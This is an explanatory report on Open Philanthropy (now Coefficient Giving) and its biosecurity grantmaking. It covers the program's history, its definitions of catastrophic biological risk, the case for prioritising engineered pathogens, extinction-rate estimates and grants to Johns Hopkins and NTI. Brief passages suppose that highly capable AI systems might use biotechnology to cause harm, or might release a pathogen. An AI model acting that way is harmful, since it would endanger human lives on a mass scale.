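# Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantmaking and its turn toward AI-enabled biological risk

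## The funder, its biosecurity program and the basic terms

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. Its staff look for problems where money could do an unusual amount of good and recommend grants that donors then pay for. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

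Since about 2015 the organisation has run a program on biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous outbreaks, natural or man-made. Few private funders focus, as it does, on outbreaks too severe for governments and societies to contain. According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, grantees work on respirators for essential workers, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Others work on rules for risky research, the sale of DNA, and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. The program added work on AI after 2022, and its spending has since risen steeply. Whether AI now dominates the program depends on what one counts as AI work, which is easy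 to misjudge because of how the organisation divides its budgets.

### Who decides and who pays

The organisation grew out of a meeting in 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz were launching Good Ventures and went for advice to GiveWell, a group that researches which charities achieve the most with a donation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project on what someone with millions or billions of dollars should fund. In 2014 the partners renamed it the Open Philanthropy Project but kept it inside GiveWell, as Open Philanthropy explained when it later set itself up as a limited liability company. It became independent in June 2017. According to GiveWell (2017), the two organisations have separate staff, money and governing bodies. Their boards overlap, however. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief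 executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director wrote that for most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Its announcements can therefore confuse outsiders. When Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its $212 million share of a very large malaria grant that August, it described the money as its own contribution and added that Good Ventures was funding it.

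Although the donor formally decides on the staff's advice, staff make most of the choices in practice. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The donors are still involved, since Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which advises her own foundation, and Moskovitz also sits on Coefficient Giving's board.

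Staff choose causes by three criteria: how many people or animals a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much a philanthropist could change. In some causes they can compare grants by numbers, such as the fall in a population's blood lead levels. This is hard to do in biosecurity because nobody can observe a small drop in the probability of a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledged that for such goals its staff rely on intermediate aims, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another.

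Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to reflect its plan to serve more donors. Outsiders had come to treat Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, and some confused the organisation with better-known ones. The word "open" also fit less well than it once had. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but Coefficient Giving says this practice did not scale. When the name changed, each program became a fund that other donors can join, and a page of featured grants for each fund replaced the central database. The biosecurity program's early reasoning may therefore be easier to trace than its recent reasoning.

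Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, who had given less than half that the year before. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside money over the two years before the renaming had gone mostly to global health. So Good Ventures probably still pays for most biosecurity grants, though the 2025 figures don't list them separately.

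Some of the money goes to companies, and the funder may receive shares in return. In October 2026 it made a standing commitment to give any shares it gets from AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest. The stated purpose is to keep the funder's work on AI policy credibly independent.

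Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity program. A separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI, pays for research and policy work on the dangers of advanced AI in general. Both fall under the organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, who oversees all its work on global catastrophic risks, but they have separate budgets. In its 2026 post, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion that year to AI safety, against more than $150 million so far for biosecurity. Grants to make AI systems obey their developers come from the AI safety budget. Only AI work paid for from the biosecurity budget bears on whether AI has taken over the biosecurity program.

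### What counts as a global catastrophic biological risk

The program's field is called global catastrophic biological risk, usually shortened to GCBR. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university institute in Baltimore, published a working definition in 2017, and ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017) reproduced it. The definition covers events in which biological agents could cause "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments, international bodies and private companies could not control even by acting together. The agents might emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory where they were engineered, or be deliberately created and released. Left unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security.

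The Johns Hopkins group set no minimum number of deaths because it wanted to include harms that a death toll would miss, such as widespread infertility. It expected a GCBR to come suddenly, when medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics) were unavailable. Size alone does not determine whether an event is a GCBR: "not all GCBRs are pandemics and not all pandemics are GCBRs". ContagionLive reads the definition as excluding the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, while HIV/AIDS may or may not qualify, depending on one's perspective.

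Other definitions use a death toll. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, also from 2017, loosely defines a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths and an existential catastrophe as human extinction. COVID-19 falls well short of 100 million deaths. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

The funder has used the term GCBR more narrowly than Johns Hopkins. In EA Global's *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update* (2018), a program officer who then spent about half their time on biosecurity described GCBRs as risks with "the potential to derail or destroy human civilization in the long-term". A pandemic that killed tens of millions and brought down several governments would fit the Johns Hopkins definition, but it might not fit this one if the world recovered within a generation. *Guarding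 Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) likewise defines GCBRs by severe damage to civilisation and a possible threat to its long-term survival.

The definition also came from a grantee. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) had recommended $16 million over three years to the Johns Hopkins center, the program's largest grant up to then, partly for an initiative on catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019), a report from the same center, drew on interviews in 2017 with 44 experts from 11 countries, who did not readily share a definition of the concept. Most thought first of the 1918 influenza or the Black Death. Those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens, disease-causing organisms that people have deliberately altered or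 built. Some interviewees disliked the term because it translates badly. Schoch-Spana and colleagues also warned that it could divide opinion, because the idea usually leaves out the endemic diseases of poorer countries.

Specialists sort outbreaks by origin. A natural outbreak starts when a pathogen passes to people, typically from animals. An accidental one starts with a failure in a laboratory or factory, and a deliberate one with an attack. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* describes the traditional defences as public health measures against natural disease, laboratory safety against accidents, and security measures and disarmament against attacks. The same division shapes what professionals focus on. In the interviews behind *Four moral models of global health security*, some people who worked on natural outbreaks did not mention accidents or attacks, though nobody argued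 that these lay outside the field.

The origin of an outbreak can be hard to establish afterward. A joint study by the World Health Organization and China, published in March 2021, judged a laboratory incident an extremely unlikely source of the COVID-19 virus, and scientists and policymakers had mixed reactions to it. Whether an outbreak was deliberate is also a separate question from whether the pathogen was engineered. An attacker could release a natural pathogen, as happened in the 2001 anthrax letters, and an engineered one could escape from a laboratory by accident.

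### AI and biotechnology terms

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, learn mainly from large amounts of text and can answer questions or carry out tasks in almost any field, including biology. The fear is that a malicious person could use one to get expert advice, asking as many questions as they needed. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's performance compared with what the same person could do using only other resources.

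Biological design tools are more specialised. They are trained on biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, and generate new sequences with properties a scientist wants. In September 2025 scientists used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then built the viruses in a laboratory. The podcast host Robert Wiblin notes that many worked and that some outperformed existing viruses of the same family. These viruses do not infect people, but they show that such tools can now design a whole working virus, whereas earlier ones designed single proteins.

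Customers can send a DNA sequence to a company, which manufactures the molecule and ships it. This service turns designs on a computer into physical DNA, and laboratories everywhere depend on it. Synthesis screening means checking the orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. IFP's *How AI can help prevent biosecurity disasters* lists screening among the defensive uses of AI, along with detecting epidemics and speeding up countermeasures.

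A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. In biology, evaluators check whether a model has knowledge or skills that would make misuse easier. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* explains that these tests allow developers or others to add safeguards once a model crosses a set threshold. U.S. government bodies also work on capability evaluation, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urged lawmakers to secure the center's funding. A high score is limited evidence of risk because it shows what the model knows but not how much a real person could do with its help.

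AI-enabled biological risk can come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems themselves. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could lower the barriers for people seeking new biological weapons. It also said that highly capable AI systems might use biotechnology to cause harm. Most of the tests and safeguards just described address human misuse.

### Biosecurity funding before 2015

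The organization that became Open Philanthropy first looked at biosecurity in 2013 and found that the field had a great deal of government money and very little private money. Its write-up, Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, is based mainly on conversations with four people: Jennifer Olsen of the Skoll Global Threats Fund, Paula Olsiewski of the Sloan Foundation, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, and Tom Inglesby, who ran the institute that later became the Johns Hopkins center. The staff described their work as "rather cursory".

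Researchers at Inglesby's institute estimated that the US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biodefence in 2012. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health received roughly $1.3 billion each, mostly for preparedness and research respectively. Only $478 million, under a tenth of the total, went to programs devoted exclusively to biosecurity. The rest paid for programs that also had other purposes, such as general science or readiness for any kind of disaster.

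Private funding for biosecurity was scarce and shrinking. The Sloan Foundation had spent $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010, some of it on better air filtration for large buildings, and then closed its program. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. The Rockefeller Foundation had put $21 million into disease surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011, and the Gates Foundation supported some relevant work. The staff knew of only one remaining philanthropy with a dedicated biosecurity program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which listed about $1.5 million in biosecurity grants in its tax filing for 2011.

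Skoll's grants come to roughly $1 for every $300 the federal government spends on programs devoted only to biosecurity. A new donor could therefore become one of the field's largest private funders with a few million dollars a year, but could not match government spending on vaccines or laboratories. Coefficient Giving initially guessed that a philanthropist's work would be mostly research and advocacy, aimed partly at how governments spent their own money.

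### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July–October 2013 | GiveWell Labs holds the interviews for its first biosecurity investigation |
| 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project |
| About 2015 | The biosecurity program begins its work and its first grants |
| January 2017 | The Johns Hopkins center receives $16 million |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell |
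| 2019 | Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now leads the program, joins Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | COVID-19 spreads worldwide |
| After 2022 | AI enters the program's priorities and grants |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | A call for proposals on engineered threats closes on 11 May; by September the year's biosecurity grants exceed $150 million |

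## Why the program concentrated on extreme and engineered risks

When GiveWell Labs first looked at biosecurity in 2013, its staff guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current threat. By 2017, staff at Open Philanthropy ranked deliberate attacks as the biggest danger and natural outbreaks as the smallest. The ranking changed because staff were now trying to prevent larger disasters and gave more weight to what biotechnology might soon make possible.

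### How biosecurity came first among global risks

In the write-up of the 2013 investigation, staff worried about natural pandemics, biological weapons and "dual use" research, which is legitimate science that could also be used for harm. They knew of no systematic estimate of any of these risks, but guessed that natural pandemics posed a greater threat than bioterrorism. Flu pandemics recur fairly often, and the one in 1918 killed about 50 million people, while the agents terrorists seemed most likely to use would probably do less damage.

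Even so, the staff expected the balance to shift. They thought that as biotechnology spread, people would need less training to make a dangerous pathogen, and that research could conceivably produce one far worse than anything in nature. They also left open how far biosecurity threats already amounted to a global catastrophic risk.

Alexander Berger, later Open Philanthropy's chief executive, compared biosecurity with other dangers in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014). Global catastrophic risks in general did well on two of the organisation's three usual criteria, the size of the problem and its neglect. They did badly on the third, how much a donor could change, because humanity has little practice at preventing such rare events. Berger tentatively judged that the size and neglect of the problem outweighed this weakness.

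Open Philanthropy quickly set aside most of the alternatives. NASA had already tracked 93% of the nearby asteroids large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. Volcanic eruptions large enough to ruin harvests worldwide seemed more worrying, but nobody can prevent one. Antibiotic resistance was growing but did not threaten civilisation, since people had lived without antibiotics until about 1940. Nuclear weapons and climate change were serious enough, but other donors already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security and hundreds of millions on climate.

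The remaining candidates, in Berger's order of preference, were biosecurity, research on cooling the planet artificially, and AI. Biosecurity appealed to Berger because it combined likely, well-understood threats with more speculative ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a note to the post saying that he rated AI considerably higher.

In its next update, Open Philanthropy (2015) ranked biosecurity first among these risks and made a full-time hire its highest priority. Staff thought that, of the risks on their list, biological threats were the most likely to disrupt civilisation on a massive scale, with the possible exception of AI. They wanted a specialist because the field was complicated. Governments, international bodies, charities and companies all worked in it, and some projects would help against both the next flu and a future engineered pathogen. Staff thought this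 overlap could make the work easier to sustain by producing visible short-term results, but could also pull the program away from its long-run purpose.

Open Philanthropy's job advertisement, *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, still gave equal weight to outbreaks "whether natural or manmade". Open Philanthropy hired Jaime Yassif for the post. According to its *New Team Members*, Yassif had been an adviser at the US Department of Defense, helping to oversee a program that secures and dismantles weapons of mass destruction abroad.

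### How engineered pathogens moved to the top

In February 2017, the program's public case still relied on the threat of natural pandemics. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* quoted the organisation as calling them "one of the biggest current risks to global welfare and stability".

Yassif made a different case in a 2017 journal essay, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. The essay concerned events that could kill more than 100 million people or do comparable harm in another way, such as by causing widespread infertility. A pandemic of that size would probably cause other systems to fail, and those failures would make it worse. Yassif argued that engineered pathogens might be more likely than natural ones to cause such an event, and recommended work on diagnostic tools and on antivirals that act against many viruses.

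The threshold matters because the 1918 pandemic, the main example behind the 2013 guess, falls below it in absolute numbers. At the same death rate, a pandemic today would kill more than 200 million people, although modern medicine would presumably lower the rate.

Claire Zabel, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, set an even higher threshold in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (2017), a talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Zabel described the program's concern as events that would kill or disable a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu. Such events could cause hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Ebola and Zika were tragedies, but they did not seem able to bring down civilisation. Zabel ranked deliberate attacks first, laboratory accidents somewhere in the middle, and natural outbreaks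 last.

Zabel discounted natural pandemics partly on historical grounds. No disease had wiped out humanity or, in recent times, come close to ending civilisation, and Zabel knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct. Medicine had also improved, and very deadly germs may limit their own spread because gravely ill people tend to stay at home. But Zabel also saw reasons for doubt, since travel now carries diseases around the world and countries depend on one another so heavily that a local collapse might have global effects.

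Zabel admitted that history also gave little support for worrying about attacks, since there had been few in recent times and there was no strong precedent for a catastrophic one. The ranking therefore depended on a forecast about technology. Gene editing was making it easier to alter organisms, made-to-order DNA was getting cheaper, and skilled laboratories were opening in more countries, all faster than governments could respond. Zabel called these views preliminary and said that many specialists would disagree. By April 2018 the program had put a similar view in writing. Open Philanthropy's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018) described a potential for global catastrophe from natural pathogens "and to a greater extent engineered" ones.

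Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now runs the program, has since gone further and assumes that technology, rather than nature, accounts for more than 99% of the biological risk of human extinction. For catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity, leaving aside AI systems that act on their own, Snyder-Beattie attributes roughly 80% of the risk to terrorists and other non-state groups, about 15% to states, and about 5% to well-meaning scientists. The scientists' share allows for surprises like mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie warns against taking the breakdown by actor too literally.

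None of this directly contradicts the 2013 guess. Snyder-Beattie still thinks a natural flu pandemic could easily kill one to ten million people, and he gives natural origins more weight among outbreaks that kill fewer than 100 million. The 2013 staff also foresaw that engineering would become more dangerous. But they were asking about the largest threat at the time, while Zabel and Snyder-Beattie were asking about threats to humanity's long-term future.

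The program also came to see less value in measures that worked against both ordinary and extreme outbreaks, which staff had liked in 2015. Zabel still expected some measures, such as lobbying governments to take biosecurity seriously, to help equally with both. But Zabel expected the worst pathogens to be highly engineered and unlike anything doctors had prepared for, so vaccines and drugs designed for those pathogens would more often help only against them.

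### What humanity's survival proves about natural risk

In 2014, Berger gave a simple version of the mathematical argument for ranking natural outbreaks low. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of lasting 300,000 years would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Since humanity has lasted that long, the true risk is probably lower.

Snyder-Beattie, the philosopher Toby Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall developed this argument more fully in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Suppose humanity has a small, constant probability *m* of dying out each year from all natural causes combined, from asteroids to disease. The chance of surviving *T* years is then exp(−*mT*), which shrinks quickly as *m* or *T* grows. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human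 species, for about two million.

| Yearly risk of extinction (*m*) | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 6 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82% | 14% |

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have been extremely unlikely to survive this long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat that rate as almost certainly too high. At 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, so they reject that rate with only modest confidence. These chances measure how well each rate fits the record. The probability that a rate is correct also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.

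Snyder-Beattie later wrote that humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years gives a firm upper bound on natural extinction risk, suggesting it is below 1 in 1 million. Survival over 200,000 years doesn't support so low a bound. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving that long if the annual risk were 1 in 1 million, and still a 37% chance if the risk were five times higher.

The record of the whole genus *Homo* comes closer to ruling out a risk of 1 in 1 million. It gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 by the modest standard, but only about 1 in 140,000 by the strict one. Ruling out 1 in 1 million even by the modest standard would take about 2.3 million years of survival. Using the genus also means counting its survival as humanity's own, although several of its species died out.

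Other evidence makes 1 in 1 million a reasonable rough estimate. Species in the human lineage lasted a median of about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The calculation also covers natural causes other than disease.

Humanity's long survival may have been luck, since only a species that survived can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a step, such as the invention of language or science, that must happen before anyone can study that record. If the step can happen early by chance, most observers in a very dangerous world will be those who reached it early, and they will look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, and in the simplest model, accounting for luck changes the bounds on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. The argument fails only if scientific observers almost always need close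 to 200,000 years to appear. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

None of this applies to engineered pathogens, because humanity's ancestors never faced them. Genetic engineering is about 50 years old. If it had brought a 1% yearly risk of extinction from the start, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving until now. Fifty years of survival therefore rules out very little, though it isn't evidence that the risk is high either. The claim that technology accounts for more than 99% of extinction risk needs a separate estimate of engineered threats. If the natural risk is 1 in 1 million a year, or about 1 in 10,000 a century, the engineered risk has to be around 1% a century to make up 99% of the total.

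Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) acknowledged in *Author Correction* that Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2019 paper, along with the investor Jaan Tallinn and the European Research Council. The program's current head therefore built part of the case for its priorities with Open Philanthropy's money. But anyone can check the paper's arithmetic, and the dispute is over how far it applies to the modern world.

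Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute accepts that the past record implies a low extinction rate, about 2 in 1 million a year by his formula for disasters that have never happened. But in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), he objects to treating the risk as constant. For most of the past 200,000 years, people lived without cities, power grids or world trade. Their survival is weak evidence that modern civilisation could withstand a natural catastrophe, and a permanent collapse might be nearly as bad as extinction.

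The bound does not cover indirect existential risks, such as a pandemic that kills so many people that the survivors can never rebuild industry. This is a serious problem for the program's argument, because Snyder-Beattie now thinks that most existential biological risk is indirect. Snyder-Beattie thinks similar reasoning holds for catastrophes short of extinction, but to a lesser extent.

Some historical evidence bears on collapse. Ord has pointed out that the great plagues killed 25 to 50 percent of the people in the regions they struck, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied it at least 14-fold.

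In November 2017 the program also awarded the researcher David Manheim a $65,308 contract to study this uncertainty, with Zabel as the grant investigator. According to Open Philanthropy's *David Manheim — Research on Existential Risk from Infectious Disease*, Manheim planned to review the literature and then develop an interview protocol for experts at places like the Centers for Disease Control. Staff wanted more rigorous risk estimates and hoped to bring talented people into the field early in their careers. Manheim's *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (2018) challenged one of the program's main premises. It argued that very large natural pandemics are harder to rule out than earlier analyses had suggested, because the historical record is a biased sample and the underlying risk changes over time.

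### Where the 1 to 3% estimate comes from

In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a catastrophe that threatens human survival at "something like 1% to 3%" in our lifetimes. By that estimate, Snyder-Beattie is more likely to die in a biological catastrophe than in a car accident. The figure is a personal judgement and does not come from a model.

Snyder-Beattie's earlier published models gave much lower numbers. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Snyder-Beattie and Piers Millett acknowledged that the probability of extinction from bioweapons "may be extremely low". The case for spending did not depend on a high probability, because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

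Others have made estimates close to 1 to 3%. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several global risks, reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford and the estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Biorisk experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, made forecasts in a 2022 tournament. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post by the researcher Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the results. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

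| Source | Natural pathogens | Engineered pathogens | Engineered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.01% | about 3% | over 99% |
| Biorisk experts, 2022 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 85% |

Ord's figures cover any permanent loss of humanity's potential over a century, while the other rows cover only extinction by 2100. Everyone rates engineered pathogens as the greater danger, but the experts put the engineered risk a hundred times higher than the superforecasters did.

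It is hard to know which group to trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, and they may be no better than anyone else at predicting events in 2100. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people already interested in existential risk. The experts' overall estimate is also hard to reconcile with their median forecast that no attack with a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimate with their forecasts for particular kinds of attack, or that they had other routes in mind, such as a release by an AI system.

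David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written a long series on inflated estimates of catastrophe, thinks the high numbers lack a supporting argument. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) reviews Ord's case for a 1 in 30 chance of disaster from engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds mostly familiar facts in it, such as laboratory leaks, the Soviet Union's vast weapons program, and the spread of biotechnology. But he quotes a specialist who concluded that, after 20 years, the Soviet program had produced nothing that would change the outcome of even a battle. He also cites experts who think terrorists would probably use an imperfect strain and crude methods of release. The deadliest known biological attack by an individual or small group, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people.

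Critics replied that the past is a poor guide when the technology is changing. One commenter on Thorstad's post pointed out that there could be no evidence in 2023 of what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Snyder-Beattie agrees that bioterrorism has been rare and feeble, but attributes this mainly to technical limits that are now weakening. In the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, he also cites the US State Department's view that Russia and North Korea still have offensive bioweapons programs.

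These replies show that the danger could grow well beyond anything in the record, but not that the risk is 1% rather than 0.01%. Some evidence may also be missing from the debate, because people who worry about biological attacks avoid publishing details that could help an attacker. Zabel gave this as one reason for keeping the talk general, and the tournament's organizers left its extinction questions out of the main discussion for the same reason. The secrecy is prudent, but it means outsiders must accept part of the argument on trust.

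### Extreme outbreaks or ordinary ones

Critics also object that ordinary diseases are killing people now. *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by the REPPARE project at the University of Leeds, found that Ginkgo Bioworks's model of pandemic deaths gave historically unrealistic odds to very deadly events and had probably overstated average yearly deaths by a wide margin. Money for pandemic preparedness comes at the expense of other health work, so exaggerating the risk can lead to more deaths. The review covered natural outbreaks, where a model can be compared with the historical record, but forecasts of engineered pandemics cannot be checked this way.

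Millett and Snyder-Beattie had answered part of this objection in 2017. They did not want donors to abandon ordinary health work, some of which also reduces extreme risks, and they pointed out that eradicating smallpox had cost under $300 million and probably saved millions of lives. They argued that even a small amount of money spent on extreme risks could do a great deal of good. They estimated the cost of saving a year of life at between ten cents and tens of dollars, if future lives count.

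The field's neglect of extreme risks strengthened the case for a specialised funder. Zabel found that most biosecurity experts worked on much smaller outbreaks, partly because money was scarce and smaller outbreaks made their work look relevant. Until shortly before the talk, discussing death tolls above a million had been almost taboo. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases.

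For a donor who cares only about people alive today, the choice depends heavily on whose estimate is right. With about eight billion people in the world, a 1 to 3% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens over the next 75 years or so averages one to three million deaths a year. Snyder-Beattie puts the toll from seasonal flu at roughly half a million a year. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01%, the average from extinction falls to about 10,000 deaths a year, far fewer than flu causes.

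The superforecasters thought disasters short of extinction were much more likely than extinction itself. They gave a 1% chance to a natural pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and a 0.8% chance to an engineered one. On those estimates, a donor focused on the present would have at least as much reason to prepare for natural pandemics as for engineered ones. Concentrating on engineered threats makes more sense for someone who places great weight on future generations or trusts the experts' higher estimates.

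## Building institutions and careers: Johns Hopkins, NTI and others

When Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program began, hardly any institutions worked explicitly on the outbreaks the program most wanted to prevent, so much of its early money went to think tanks, fellowships and students. By 2024 it had recommended at least $55 million for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and almost $30 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works against weapons of mass destruction. Other organisations and individual students received smaller sums.

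### What earlier foundations left behind

The Sloan Foundation helped create the field before leaving it in 2010. According to the foundation's history of its biosecurity program, the program supported the University of Pittsburgh center that later moved to Johns Hopkins. It also paid for Interpol to train police around the world in preventing bioterrorism, and for a National Academies report on the misuse of biological research. The foundation links its work to a rise of more than 2,000 percent in US biodefence funding over the decade, though the anthrax letters of 2001 are a more obvious cause.

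Sloan left biosecurity largely because it usually funds a subject for about ten years and then moves on, as its program director explained in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013). Many of the groups it had supported were still working on biosecurity in 2013, but political interest had faded, which Olsiewski thought was normal after several years without a major attack.

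The Johns Hopkins center came to rely heavily on government grants and contracts. A think tank in that position works on what agencies want to buy, and its senior staff spend much of their time raising money and managing contracts. It may also hesitate to criticise the officials who fund it. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) concludes that the center strongly influenced policy in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but finds less clear evidence of influence since then. It attributes this to tight funding, the loss of independence and the government's declining interest.

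General support, which an organisation may spend as it sees fit, was meant to fix the first two of these problems. If the donor also promises the money for several years, the organisation can hire permanent staff and turn down contracts that do not fit its priorities. The donor gives up some control. Open Philanthropy had planned for this kind of grant from the start. When it advertised for its first biosecurity program officer, it listed a lasting infrastructure for policy research and advocacy among its interests.

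### The first grant and Jaime Yassif's $40 million

One of the earliest grants, in 2015, was $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group of former American officials led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge. The panel held four meetings at which experts described the state of the country's defences, and then wrote recommendations. By early February 2015 it had raised only about $125,000 of its roughly $570,000 budget and had postponed its third meeting. All of its early money came from the biodefence industry. Open Philanthropy guessed that without the grant, the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and tried to publish a reduced version of its report.

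Staff also wanted to see how the panel, a large group of experts, would rank biosecurity policies, because they had not yet hired a specialist and did not think they could do it themselves. They expected to disagree with the panel on some points. The panel concentrated on protecting the United States, while the staff cared about people everywhere. The panel also probably gave more weight than the staff did to agents such as anthrax, which does not spread from person to person and so is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

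Open Philanthropy staff acknowledged that a similar report in 2011 seemed to have changed little, and they did not expect to establish with much confidence whether the panel had caused any change in policy. In its report, published in October 2015, the panel called for a single national biodefence strategy. Congress required one by law at the end of 2016, and the White House released it in 2018. This is roughly what the staff had hoped for, but it is unclear from these events how much the panel contributed, let alone the grant.

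The panel later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. According to Open Philanthropy's grants database, it received another $4.6 million in general support in 2025, about 15 times the original grant.

Yassif, the program's first full-time specialist, recommended and managed about $40 million in grants, according to her NTI biography, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. Spread over roughly three years, that total is consistent with Open Philanthropy's initial plan to spend $10 million to $15 million a year. The grants supported new biosecurity work at several think tanks, leadership training, and projects in China and India. Around $29 million of the total appears to have gone to Johns Hopkins and NTI. In the biography, NTI also credits the grants with having "rebuilt the field", but NTI was one of the main recipients and later employed Yassif.

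### Johns Hopkins

The center has received two kinds of money: large grants for its general work, and smaller ones for fellowships and degrees.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $2,744,000 | Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, for three years |
| January 2017 | $16,000,000 | General support, health security work and an initiative on catastrophic risks, for three years |
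| June 2018 | $127,600 | Fellowship and panel at a synthetic biology conference |
| September 2019 | $20,192,755 | Policy research, communications, advocacy and the Emerging Leaders fellowship, for three years |
| February 2020 | $1,860,000 | Master's and PhD program |
| After February 2020 | $3,908,161 | Doctoral program and scholarships, for three years |
| 2023 | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity and the reduction of catastrophic pandemic risks, for three years |
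| May 2023 | $381,220 | Health Security Scholars, for early-career policy work |
| 2024 | $86,981 | Health Security Scholars |

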